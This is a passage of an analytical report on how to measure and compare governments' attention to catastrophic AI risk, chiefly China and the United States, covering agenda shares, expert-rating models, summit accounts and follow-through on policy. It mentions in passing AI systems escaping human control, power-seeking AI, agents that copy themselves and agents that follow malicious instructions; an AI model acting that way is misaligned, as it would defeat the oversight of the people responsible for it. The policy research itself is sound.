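The comparison changes if an item has to pass the coding rule's tests of scale and cause. When Xi referred to "unprecedented risks" in April 2025, he named neither a mass harm nor its cause, so the Politburo scores zero. Congress scores at least one for the December hearing on AI and biosecurity, the only one of the 19 hearings whose title clearly refers to catastrophic misuse. Reading every transcript might add others.

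| Venue, 2025 | All items | On AI | Share (95% interval) | On catastrophic risk | Share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo study sessions | 5 | 1 | 20% (0.5–72%) | 0 | 0% (0–52%) |
| Congressional hearings | 1,801 | At least 19 | 1.1% (0.6–1.6%) | At least 1 | 0.06% (0.001–0.3%) |
| House Energy and Commerce hearings | 47 | 7 | 15% (6–28%) | 1 | 2% (0.05–11%) |

Congress now ranks above the Politburo, but only because of one hearing out of 1,801. The Politburo's count of zero in five sessions is compatible with almost any true share up to about half. Even a leadership that devoted 10% of its sessions to catastrophic AI risk would have none in a set of five 59% of the time. The upper limit would fall below 5% only after 72 sessions without one on the subject, which would take eight to 14 years at the Politburo's recent pace of five to nine sessions a year.

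Coders' judgement also affects the two venues' shares differently. If a lenient coder counted Xi's "unprecedented risks" as catastrophic, the Politburo's share would rise from 0% to 20%. Counting one more doubtful hearing would raise Congress's share by less than 0.06 percentage points.

### Change against the country's own past

A researcher can also ask whether a government is paying more attention than it used to:

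standardised score = (this year's value − average of past years) ÷ standard deviation of past years

A score of 2 means that the year's figure is two standard deviations above the country's usual level. Because the score has no units, a researcher can compare witnesses in Washington with study sessions in Beijing. The score also removes any constant publication bias. If a government always publishes a quarter of its discussions, that fraction multiplies every term and cancels out.

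The method assumes that the past years are a fair baseline and that there are enough of them to estimate normal variation. The Lugar Center's *Compare Current Committees*, last updated in March 2024, uses a simpler version that shows each congressional committee's hearings as a percentage of its historical average. This works for large committees such as House Energy and Commerce, which had held 94 hearings against an average of 167, or 59%. It works less well when the average is very small. The House Administration Committee scored 596% on investigative hearings because it had held four against an average of 0.7.

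AI has the same problem in the Politburo, whose only published sessions on it took place in 2018 and 2025. The standardised score for 2025 depends on where the baseline starts:

| Baseline | Average AI sessions a year | Standard deviation | Score for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–24 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 3.2 |
| 2018–24 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 2.3 |
| 2019–24 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

For Congress, Stanford HAI's witness counts for 2017, 2022 and 2023 (5, 18 and 131) would make a very short baseline, against which the 102 witnesses in 2025 score 0.7. China therefore seems to have had the more unusual year, but the US score is low partly because the baseline includes the exceptionally high count from 2023. The 2025 count is nearly six times the 2022 count but 22% below the 2023 count, so even the direction of change depends on the starting year.

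None of this measures attention to catastrophic risk. The Politburo's study sessions would probably score zero on it in every year, so the standard deviation would be zero and the scores couldn't be standardized. The method also can't distinguish a government that has always cared about a risk from one that never has, since both would score close to zero. It is therefore a poor measure of neglectedness on its own.

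### A ladder of described levels

Counts give a regulator's guidance and a president's order the same weight. A ladder takes account of authority level by describing what a government has to do to reach each step:

| Level | What has happened during the year |
|---|---|
| 0 | No official mention of catastrophic AI risk |
| 1 | An official adviser or technical body describes the risk |
| 2 | A minister, regulator or legislative committee describes it |
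| 3 | A policy document issued for the whole government describes it |
| 4 | The top leader names the risk in person |
| 5 | The top leader names the risk and assigns responsibility for dealing with it |

country's score = highest level that any of its signals reached

For 2025, both countries arguably reach level 3. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan warned that powerful models might help people develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and assigned a Commerce Department centre to test for such dangers. In November, China's State Council information office published its arms control white paper, which included the passage on AI and dual-use chemicals. That passage counts only if a coder accepts that "dual-use chemicals" refers to possible weapons, which seems fair in a document about arms control.

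A different coding choice could easily break the tie. A coder who treats a White House plan as the president's own words could put the United States at level 5, because the plan also assigns responsibility. In 2026, a broad reading would move China up to level 4 because of Xi's sentence in Shanghai about loss of control. The ladder records only the highest step a country reaches, so one sentence can raise its score as much as a year of work.

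The ladder also puts the steps in the same order for every country. In China a leader's phrase often comes before the detailed policy, while an American agency may work for years on a risk that the president never mentions. Moving from 3 to 4 also isn't necessarily as large an increase in attention as moving from 1 to 2, so averaging scores across countries or years can mislead.

### Treating attention as hidden

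The most ambitious method starts from the idea that nobody can observe attention directly. Researchers see only signals, which are easier to produce in some countries than in others. A simple model is:

chance that a signal appears = F(β × attention − difficulty)

F is the standard normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability. β measures how closely the signal follows attention. The model gives each signal its own difficulty in each country.

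Suppose two governments both have attention of 0.5, and β is 1. If a congressional hearing has a difficulty of −1, the chance of seeing one is F(1.5), or 93%. If a Politburo study session has a difficulty of 1.5, the chance is F(−1), or 16%. With this model, unlike with any of the other methods, researchers can therefore attribute the lack of a study session to its difficulty instead of to indifference.

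But the signals' difficulties are also unknown. If a researcher raises China's attention by 1 and also raises the difficulty of every Chinese signal by 1, all the probabilities stay the same. Chinese data alone can't distinguish an attentive government whose signals are rare from an inattentive one whose signals are common. Comparing the countries requires either a signal that works the same way in both or people who can judge both on one scale.

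There is also very little data. With four political systems, six signals in each and four years, a researcher would have 96 yes-or-no observations. The model would have to estimate 40 unknowns (24 difficulties and 16 levels of attention) in addition to β, so the results would depend heavily on the starting assumptions.

### How V-Dem handles experts who use scales differently

V-Dem, a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, has the same problem on a much larger scale, and its dataset includes both democracies and dictatorships. It relies on more than 4,200 experts, and usually about five of them rate each country in each year. On freedom from political killings, for example, 0 means the state practises them systematically and 4 means there are none. For the scores in between, experts have to choose between words such as "somewhat" and "mostly".

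Two experts may agree about the facts but interpret those words differently. Marquardt and Pemstein (2018), in *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data*, point out that an average of their scores may then be inaccurate. V-Dem instead uses item response theory, a family of models that came from educational testing. As Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) explain in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, each expert has a separate reliability and separate thresholds for moving from one score to the next:

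chance of score k = F(γₖ − βz) − F(γₖ₋₁ − βz)

Here z is the true level in the country, β is the expert's reliability, and the γs are the expert's thresholds. Suppose z is 0.5 and β is 1. A lenient expert whose threshold for a 3 is 0.2 will give a score of at least 3 about 62% of the time, while a strict expert whose threshold is 0.8 will do so about 38% of the time. The model can treat that gap as a difference between the experts if it has enough overlapping ratings to estimate their thresholds.

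V-Dem gets some of this overlap from bridge coders, who rate a second country over a long period, and lateral coders, who rate several other countries for one year. Few experts know enough countries to do this widely. The model's starting assumptions matter more where these links are sparse. When the team began from a neutral assumption, the model pulled the Netherlands towards the middle of the scale and lowered its score for 2013–14, the only period when every expert agreed it had no political killings. V-Dem now starts from the experts' average scores and adjusts them when there is evidence that experts use different thresholds. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not correct differences in scale use where that evidence is missing.

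Several of their other choices would help in measuring attention to AI. They tried assuming that each year resembles the one before, but this gave Germany a better score for the years of the Holocaust than any expert intended, because the good post-war scores pulled it up. If China's agenda moves in jumps, the same assumption would spread one burst of attention over the quiet years around it. They also treat a stretch of years in which no expert changes a rating as one observation, since experts tend to judge the whole period at once. A researcher could likewise count a repeated Party phrase as one observation.

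Experts' points of reference differ too. V-Dem's specialists on the period before 1900 tended to give higher scores than its other experts, probably because they were used to worse governments. Both groups rated the years 1900–1920, so the team could estimate the gap and adjust for it. Someone who has followed AI policy since 2018 might find the official texts of 2025 impressive, while someone who started after the break-ins of 2026 might find them thin. Having both rate the same few years would show how much their standards differ.

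V-Dem's model assumes that each expert applies a single set of thresholds to all countries, which fits this subject poorly. An American expert who believes White House statements but dismisses similar language from Beijing as propaganda would violate this assumption, as would a Chinese expert who did the reverse. Pemstein and colleagues are considering how to deal with this problem.

### Anchoring vignettes

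V-Dem also links countries through anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary cases that every expert rates on the same scale as real ones. Because everyone reads the same description, differences in its ratings come from differences between the experts. V-Dem has used vignettes since 2016.

Here is how two vignettes might work for catastrophic AI risk, with invented ratings from 0 to 4:

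| Case | American expert | Chinese expert |
|---|---|---|
| A: A technical agency's voluntary guidance mentions AI-assisted biological weapons. No senior official has spoken about them. | 1 | 2 |
| B: The most powerful official warns that AI could help terrorists to build such weapons, and gives a ministry six months to write a plan. | 3 | 4 |
| The expert's own country | 2 | 3 |

On the raw scores, China is ahead by 3 to 2, but the Chinese expert also rated both imaginary cases, vignettes A and B, one point higher. The simplest adjustment replaces each score with its position relative to the vignettes: below A, level with A, between A and B, level with B, or above B. Each expert placed their own country between A and B, so the adjusted ratings are equal. V-Dem uses a more elaborate version that treats the vignettes as additional countries in its model.

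Vignettes work only if experts judge imaginary cases by the same standard as real ones and all understand the descriptions in the same way. Both conditions are hard to meet here. Experts would recognize China in a vignette where a ruling party's leaders hear a lecture, and the United States in one with a subcommittee hearing, so their opinions of those governments might affect their judgments. The title "head of government" would also mislead, because China's premier holds that post but ranks below the General Secretary, so it is safer to describe what an official can do. Ambiguous words such as *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", can also make the Chinese and English versions describe different cases.

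Some vignettes will fail anyway. V-Dem checks whether experts rank its vignettes in the expected order and rewrites those that cause confusion. A study of political attention to AI risk could test a dozen vignettes on a small group of experts and keep the ones that people in every country rank in the same order.

### What to report

| Method | Subject | China, 2025 | United States, 2025 | Ranks higher |
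|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of agenda | AI of any kind | 20% | 1.1% | China |
| Share of agenda | Catastrophic risk | 0% | 0.06% | United States |
| Change against own past (2018–24 for China; 2017, 2022 and 2023 for the US) | AI of any kind | 2.3 | 0.7 | China |
| Ladder | Catastrophic risk | 3 | 3 | Neither |
| Hidden attention | Either | Too little data | Too little data | – |

China ranks first in both rows on AI in general but in neither row on catastrophic risk, so the choice of subject affects the ranking at least as much as the choice of formula. It would therefore be easy to pick a row that supports a preferred conclusion.

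Comparing trends is safer than comparing levels, because a constant publication rate doesn't affect a trend. If Beijing publishes a tenth of its discussions of a risk and Washington publishes half, a doubling of discussion in both capitals still doubles the published records in both. Changes in method can distort a trend, as when Britain's total in the AI Index fell by more than half between editions. A trend based on one or two study sessions is mostly noise, so a longer series from Chinese regulators or ministries would be more informative, even though those bodies have less authority.

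To compare levels of attention, it is best to show several signals side by side with their counts, denominators and intervals. Combining them into one score requires weights, and the choice of weights can change which country ranks higher. Suppose China scores 0.9 on attention from its leaders and 0.2 on attention from its legislature, while the United States scores 0.4 and 0.8. With equal weights, the United States leads 0.60 to 0.55. If leaders count for 60%, China leads 0.62 to 0.56. Both weightings are defensible, so anyone who needs a single score should fix the weights before seeing the data and publish the separate signals alongside the score.

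## Testing whether the signals reflect real attention

A government can keep its worries about catastrophic AI risk private, or discuss the risk publicly with no intention of acting. Careful coding of public statements won't reveal either, because coders see only the words. Researchers can get some evidence by comparing two governments' accounts of the same meeting and by checking what officials did in the months after a statement.

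### Hidden attention and insincere words

| | Little later action | Much later action |
|---|---|---|
| **Little said in public** | Probably little attention | Hidden attention |
| **Much said in public** | Possibly insincere words | Words that matched attention |

Governments can hide their attention to AI risk or exaggerate it in public, so a researcher who corrects only for secrecy will raise China's score, and one who corrects only for propaganda will lower it.

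Democracies produce both errors. Their officials work on classified matters, brief legislators privately and negotiate in closed trilogues, so some attention leaves no public record. Elections also reward promises that voters notice, and a politician may have left office before anyone checks whether a promise led to anything. Leaders can also understate their concern. When reporters asked Donald Trump in September 2026 about American laboratories' calls for a coordinated slowdown, he replied, "We're leading China in AI, and frankly I want to keep it that way", according to Hürriyet Daily News. A coder would find no concern in that answer, although Trump had ordered classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities three months earlier.

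In China, leaders decide what to publish and sometimes publish nothing, as with the missing 13th study session. Outsiders also have fewer ways to force public discussion of a subject. Kevin Xu, an American technology investor, told AFP that the two countries' AI safety problems are mostly similar, but that in China they "don't get litigated or go viral in public". Insincere statements also have different causes than in a democracy. Officials repeat the leader's phrases because silence could look disloyal, and diplomats describe China as the responsible power because that helps it abroad.

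A debate at the UN Security Council in September 2025 shows how little can be learned from a diplomatic speech about a government's concern over AI risk. Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese vice foreign minister, said that AI should stay under human control at all times and warned that terrorists could misuse it. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* (2025) reports both speeches. Ma sounded more worried, but his speech committed China to very little. Kratsios was objecting to who would govern AI rather than denying that it was dangerous.

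Ministers may sincerely promise action and then fail to deliver it because they lose an election or an argument with the treasury. Checking whether action followed therefore measures how reliable a signal is, not whether the speaker was sincere. Reliability matters more when judging how neglected a problem is, because sincere concern that produces no work adds nothing to the resources the problem receives.

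### Two accounts of the same meeting

When two leaders meet, both governments usually describe the conversation. Comparing their accounts of the same meeting tests each government's publishing habits. A subject that both governments mention almost certainly came up. If only one mentions it, either the other left it out or the first exaggerated.

Joe Biden's meeting with Xi Jinping in Lima in November 2024 is a useful benchmark. According to a Reuters report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, the White House said the two leaders affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and China's official summary included the same point.

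The accounts of Trump's meeting with Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 had much less in common. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed AI, along with money laundering and infectious diseases, among five areas with "good potential" for joint work. *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the American side did not acknowledge discussing AI. However, Fortune (2025) reported Trump saying that he and Xi had discussed sales of American computer chips to China, and that China would speak to the chipmaker Nvidia. Each side may have described the part of a conversation about AI that suited it. Neither account mentioned danger, so a coder looking for mentions of catastrophic risk would record nothing for either country.

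By the time Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, AI had become a much larger subject. In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to work together to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", his administration's preferred term for AI.

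The most specific claim came a day later from the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in all military decisions made with AI and to let no major operation begin without them. The Reuters report of the interview, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), cites no written document for the agreement. Xinhua's account doesn't mention the military. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

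| Meeting | In both sides' accounts | Only from the US side | Only from the Chinese side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | – | – |
| Busan, October 2025 | Nothing about AI | Chip sales (Trump, speaking afterwards) | AI as an area for joint work |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Some form of human control | Human involvement in military decisions (Bessent, on television) | Guarding against AI's security risks; Trump's request for cooperation |

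How much China's silence counts against Bessent's claim depends on how often China publishes agreements of this kind. If p is the chance that the agreement was real, judged before looking at China's account, and m is the chance that China would publish a real one, then after finding nothing:

chance that the agreement was real = p(1 − m) ÷ [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)]

Suppose a researcher thinks, after Bessent's interview, that the agreement was 80% likely to be real. If China publishes half of its real agreements of this kind, its silence lowers the figure to 67%. If it publishes nine out of ten, the figure falls to 29%. Both results assume that China wouldn't publish an agreement that never happened.

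The Lima meeting suggests that China is willing to publish an agreement about human control of weapons, which makes its silence in 2026 a stronger reason to doubt Bessent's claim. But Lima is only one earlier case, and Bessent's claim is much broader, covering all major military action at a time when Xi is asking the armed forces to use more unmanned, intelligent technology. Reuters cited only Bessent's interview, which adds to the doubt because the White House had good reason to publicise a success in writing. Perhaps Xi made his usual general remark about human control, Trump agreed, and Bessent described the exchange in military terms. This is a guess, but it would fit both accounts. A coder should record the agreement as an oral claim by one side and give it less weight than the Lima statement.

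### An agreed word that only one side uses

The leaders' meeting in Washington in September 2026 produced more definite claims. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November.

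CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports another White House claim, that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Eight weeks later, Xinhua used "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's remarks in Shenzhen and "super intelligence" only when paraphrasing Trump. China may have accepted the term only for the title of the dialogue, or Xi may have agreed out of politeness without intending to change anything. Either way, the White House's account would have been a poor predictor of how China's state media wrote about AI.

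The new term also makes keyword searches less reliable. Before September 2026, an American official who mentioned superintelligence probably meant a possible future system more capable than people. The administration now uses "super intelligence" for all AI, including systems already in use. A count of the word in American documents would rise sharply even if attention to catastrophic risk did not increase.

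At both meetings, Xi asked for human control while Trump argued against restrictions. The headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes the September meeting this way, and Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) describes the November meeting similarly. Because Xi took the same position twice, his remark is less likely to have been incidental, though a coder should still count it only once.

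The incident channel and the dialogue are better tests, because officials either use them or don't. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions neither. Minutes, a list of participants or evidence that one country had warned the other about an incident would be a better sign of real attention than another joint expression of concern.

### What happened after Xi asked for an emergency system

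A statement is more convincing evidence of real attention if it leads to something that requires money, time or political support. Rules, drills, staff and budgets could all count. Researchers should set the deadline for this follow-through in advance, so that they can't keep waiting until something turns up.

In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo that China needed systems for monitoring AI risks, early warning and emergency response. Five months later, on 22 September, the standards committee TC260 released guidelines for responding to AI emergencies. They sort incidents into three kinds:

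- harmful or illegal content, which includes AI systems that share hacking techniques;
- data leaks, tampering and poisoning (corrupting the data that a model learns from);
- attacks on the AI system itself.

The guidelines also set four severity levels, based on the importance of the affected service, the business loss and the harm to society. Companies should form incident response teams, hold drills, monitor their systems in real time and report significant incidents to regulators. In serious cases, they may have to suspend a service or retrain a model.

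*AI Safety in China #23* treats the guidelines as an effort to carry out Xi's request. They are evidence that the request reached the people who write technical standards, but they barely cover catastrophic risks. They briefly mention AI-assisted cyberattacks but not loss of control or other dangerous misuse. One example they give of the most severe kind of incident is large-scale misinformation that threatens national security. The newsletter reasonably points out that the same reporting channels could later help in a worse emergency, but a team that has practised removing false stories might not know how to stop an AI agent that copies itself.

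The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents came closer to that problem. The Straits Times reports that they require developers to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They came 13 months after Xi's speech, so a researcher who had set a one-year deadline would have missed them.

Xi's call passes the test on rules but only partly on drills, because the guidelines tell companies to hold drills and there is little public evidence of how many do. There appears to be no public figure for the officials or money that Beijing assigned to the work. That gap is hard to interpret because China publishes much less about its ministries' spending than Britain or the United States does, so a test based on budgets would favour governments that publish more about their spending.

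### The same test in Washington, London and Brussels

**United States.** In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House called for the government to evaluate the national security risks of advanced Chinese models. The Commerce Department's testing centre published its first assessment, of DeepSeek's models, on 30 September. By June 2026 the department had published only three, all of them weeks or months late, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS. CNAS was also still urging the government to create the information-sharing centre for AI security that the plan had promised.

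This apparently weak result is partly a publication problem. CNAS says the delays came after staff had finished their technical analysis, so a count of published reports would understate their work. The assessments also covered more than catastrophic risk. CNAS highlights the DeepSeek assessment's finding that agents based on the company's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. This matters for security, but it doesn't measure whether the models could help build a biological weapon.

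**United Kingdom.** On 26 October 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, gave a speech warning that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and that, in extreme cases, people could lose control of it completely. He announced an AI Safety Institute, which the government launched a week later. The institute grew out of a taskforce that had received £100 million earlier in 2023. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical staff and had published the results of tests on five models. Judged by staff, money and testing, Sunak's speech was therefore a reliable signal, although it did not lead to a law. The promise in the King's Speech of July 2024 did not lead to one either, so the same country can produce a reliable signal and an unreliable one within a year.

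**European Union.** In her State of the Union address on 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen quoted a statement by AI researchers and executives that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Of the four signals, this one was followed by the most binding action. On 24 January 2024 the Commission decided to create the AI Office, which it expected to employ more than 140 people. The AI Act's duties for developers of models with systemic risk began to apply in August 2025, and under the original timetable the Commission would be able to fine them from August 2026.

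| Signal | First concrete step | Delay | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: Xi's speech, April 2025 | Guidelines on emergency response | 5 months | Loss of control; public figures for staff and money |
| US: AI Action Plan, July 2025 | First published assessment of a Chinese model | 10 weeks | Prompt, regular publication |
| UK: Sunak's speech, October 2023 | Launch of the AI Safety Institute | 1 week | Legal powers over developers |
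| EU: von der Leyen's address, September 2023 | Decision to create the AI Office | 4 months | Power to impose fines until 2026 |

The delays are a poor way to rank the four. Sunak could act within a week because his officials had already prepared what he announced. Von der Leyen spoke three months after the European Parliament voted for duties on powerful models, so the Act would probably have included such duties without her speech. China had mentioned AI in its national emergency plan two months before Xi addressed the Politburo.

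To test whether signals predict action, a researcher also needs cases without a signal. Suppose new rules followed within a year for six of ten technological risks that leaders warned about, and for six of 20 comparable risks that they never mentioned. The rates are 60% and 30%, so new rules were twice as likely when leaders had given a warning. If both rates were 60%, warnings would not help predict new rules, even though rules followed most of them. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for AI risk in several countries, and the four signals here are well known and easier to remember because something followed.

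### Can the People's Daily predict policy?

Julian TszKin Chan and Weifeng Zhong made a broader attempt to predict Chinese policy from official text with the Policy Change Index, described in *Reading China* (2018). They used the full text of the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, from 1951 to 2018. They assumed that the Party uses the newspaper to prepare officials and the public for new policies, so a change in what its editors put on the front page should come before a change in what the government does.

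The method has three steps:

1. Train a machine learning model on five years of articles, so that it learns to predict which ones appeared on the front page.
2. Apply the model to articles from the next three months.
3. Compare its performance in the two periods. If it suddenly does worse, the editors' priorities have probably changed.

Chan and Zhong measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's front-page predictions that were right with the share of front-page articles it found. The index is the absolute difference between the model's F1 scores for the two periods. For example, if the model scores 0.80 on articles from the five years and 0.62 on articles from the next quarter, the index is 0.18.

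The model requires no background knowledge of Chinese politics, which reduces the risk that researchers will find what they expect. Chan and Zhong compared peaks in the index with major turning points, such as the Great Leap Forward of 1958 and the economic reforms that began in 1978, and concluded that the index tends to change before policy does.

That is a comparison with past events, so it does not give an accuracy rate for forecasts. China has had few turning points on that scale since 1951, and someone who already knows the history can find an event to match almost any peak. A stricter test would be to publish each prediction in advance and count false alarms as well as successes. The index also shows that priorities have changed but not how, so researchers have to read the articles the model misclassified to find out what became more or less important.

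The index would be of little direct use for tracking attention to AI risk, which takes up a tiny part of the newspaper. The Party could double its coverage of loss of control without noticeably affecting the model's performance. A researcher could train a model only on articles about AI, but few of them would concern catastrophe, and the results might depend on a handful of front pages.

The research gives a reason to take some Chinese official language seriously. If the Party uses its newspaper to tell officials what to do, those words have consequences even when nobody debates them. This reasoning applies much more to texts for officials at home than to what Xi tells Trump.

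### The dispute over China's motives

Some analysts think Chinese leaders are increasingly worried about advanced AI itself, and the changes between the two versions of China's safety framework support this view. The Straits Times notes that the 2025 version added a sudden "leap" in intelligence to the earlier scenario of an AI that seeks power. The Reuters report it carried concludes that Chinese authorities consider loss of control serious enough to plan for. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that both countries were developing "a more realistic and shared understanding" of the risks.

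Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, thinks recent incidents and the pace of automated AI development have moved the subject up Beijing's list of priorities. But he says Beijing sees AI as "something closer to electricity or the automobile", very useful and manageable through regulation. Tse's organisation wants cooperation on safety, which gives him a reason to emphasise common ground, so his doubts are more persuasive than his claim that Beijing's priorities have shifted.

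Others think Beijing cares mostly about the Party's power and China's position in the world. CNAS argues that the Party treats AI as a tool of political control, economic dominance and competition between great powers. *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by Business Standard, says that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, emphasised safety in his essay but saw the risks mainly in terms of political control, foreign threats and strategic rivalry.

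These explanations conflict less than they appear to. Much of CNAS's evidence is about how the Party uses AI, which doesn't show what the Party fears. CNAS itself says the Party doesn't tolerate independent centres of power. An AI system that escaped human control and sought resources would be one, so a leader who cared only about keeping power would still have a reason to prevent it.

One argument is that motives may not matter, because neglectedness depends on the resources that go into reducing the risk. A reliable way to shut down an AI agent works just as well whether the regulator who required it was worried about human extinction or a leak of state secrets. A researcher could then look only at what China requires, tests and pays for, instead of trying to infer Xi's motives.

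The argument works only where different motives lead to the same precautions. Monitoring AI agents and reporting incidents serve several purposes. But filtering political content does almost nothing to protect against engineered viruses, and a government concerned about foreign spies might accept risky experiments if they take place at home. Motives also help predict what a government will do when safety conflicts with growth or military strength, which past precautions may not reveal.

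In September 2026, Rao reported that Beijing was warning about the dangers of AI while dismissing American calls to slow its development. This seems at first to show that the warnings don't reflect real attention, since Chinese leaders who feared losing control might have been expected to welcome a slower race.

But the warning and the rejection came from different texts. Chen's essay never mentioned the proposed slowdown, according to Bloomberg. The Global Times, a Party-owned newspaper, attacked Anthropic's proposal as a "Cold War" tactic, in the words of a Straits Times headline. A newspaper has much less authority than a minister, although its editors probably wouldn't attack the idea if they thought the leadership supported it.

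The proposal gave Beijing other reasons to object. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had suggested coordination between companies, the United States and other democracies, which left China out. Sun said China worries that "security" may become a tool for restricting its technology. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres. A Chinese leader could fear losing control of AI and still conclude that this particular slowdown would leave China behind.

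Trump also rejected a slowdown, for a similar reason. If China's refusal proves that its warnings are insincere, the same rule must apply to the United States, whose government has ordered tests of dangerous capabilities while trying to stay ahead. A more informative test would be whether both countries adopt a precaution that burdens them about equally and gives neither an advantage, such as promptly telling each other about serious incidents. They could do this through the channel they announced in September.

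## How measurement errors distort global estimates of neglectedness

To estimate how neglected catastrophic AI risk is worldwide, an analyst has to combine the figures for each country:

measured global attention = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …

measured neglectedness = 1 ÷ measured global attention

Here m is the attention the analyst measures in a country and w is the country's weight. The inverse comes from the earlier formula, in which neglectedness is proportional to 1/R. Each m can be wrong in two ways:

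m = (capture rate × true attention) + false matches

The capture rate is the share of real attention that the analyst's records include. False matches are items on other subjects that a coder marked as being about catastrophic AI risk, such as a hearing on chatbots and children.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose true attention is 6 units in the democracies and 4 in China, and both have a weight of 1. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

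| Case | Democracies | China | Total | Neglectedness | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True attention | 6 | 4 | 10 | 0.100 | – |
| A legislative count that includes a tenth of China's attention | 6 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 0.156 | 1.56 times too high |
| A count of every Chinese use of "AI safety" | 6 | 12 | 18 | 0.056 | 44% too low |

Missing records can do only limited damage to the global figure. If s is China's share of true attention and c is the capture rate for China, missing Chinese records multiply global neglectedness by:

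1 ÷ [1 − s(1 − c)]

With s at 0.4, a count that found nothing in China would overstate global neglectedness by a factor of only 1.67, but false matches could understate it by any factor. If a careless keyword search gave China 40 units, for example, the total would be 46 and neglectedness would look 78% lower than it is. Checking the search terms may therefore be more useful for a global total than worrying about secret meetings.

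Missing records distort an estimate for China alone much more than a global one. The legislative count that is wrong by a factor of 1.56 for the world makes the risk look ten times as neglected in China as it really is.

### Six biases and their directions

| Bias | Where it is usually strongest | Measured attention | Measured neglectedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing records | Countries or bodies outside the dataset | Too low | Too high |
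| Unequal openness | One-party states, and closed meetings in democracies | Too low | Too high |
| Cheap speech | Legislatures where parties compete for votes | Too high | Too low |
| Broad safety vocabulary | Chinese texts, though English has the same problem | Too high | Too low |
| Repetition down a hierarchy | China | Too high | Too low |
| English-language sources | Any country that works in another language | Too low | Too high |

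An analyst's choice of which bodies to include can leave records out. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), the international network of AI safety institutes did not initially include China. An analyst who used the membership list to find governments that test advanced AI would have given China a zero. In February 2025, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as a counterpart to those institutes. Including the association only partly fills the gap, because Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that little had been publicly reported about it.

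The safety records of Chinese companies have similar gaps. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) covers a review of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the models, and for only nine at or before launch. Since companies may test models privately, the share they tested could be anywhere from 3.6% to nearly all. These figures are also weak evidence of how much attention the government gives AI risk.

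Broad vocabulary has the opposite effect. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, describes a state-led project to address concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). *Chinese AISI Counterparts* notes that the industry ministry's think tank, CAICT, tests models for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". Chinese standards for generative AI also increasingly include political requirements, according to research cited in HRIC's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026). A count of "AI safety" could include all of this work, even if little of it concerns catastrophe.

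Repetition can inflate a count of institutions as well as a count of documents. In 2024 the city governments of Shanghai and Beijing each set up a laboratory for AI safety and governance. If both were responding to the same signal from the leadership, counting the two laboratories would count one decision twice. The Shanghai laboratory may also have done very little, since Concordia AI's year-end review in *AI Safety in China* found no news of its activity after the launch.

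Relying on English-language sources can hide whole groups of researchers. An older forum post, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, named one significant AI safety group in China and mentioned one other doing technical work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). The writer had looked through China's effective altruism and AI safety forums, where most posts were in English and many users were expatriates. By May 2024, Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) had identified 11 key research groups from their technical papers. Growth in the field may explain some of the difference, but the forums were probably a poor place to find Chinese university laboratories.

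The newsletter China AI Bulletin says people outside China often discuss international coordination with "an incomplete or outdated picture" of work there. The newsletter exists to fill that gap and so has a reason to emphasise it, but the two counts of research groups support its point. English sources may also make the Chinese texts they cover look unusually concerned with catastrophe, because AI safety newsletters choose to translate the passages on that subject.

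### Why errors that cancel are still a problem

Biases in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a search finds only a quarter of China's 4 units of attention but adds 3 units of false matches. China's score is then 4 and the world total is 10, both correct, even though three-quarters of the Chinese material it counted is about something else.

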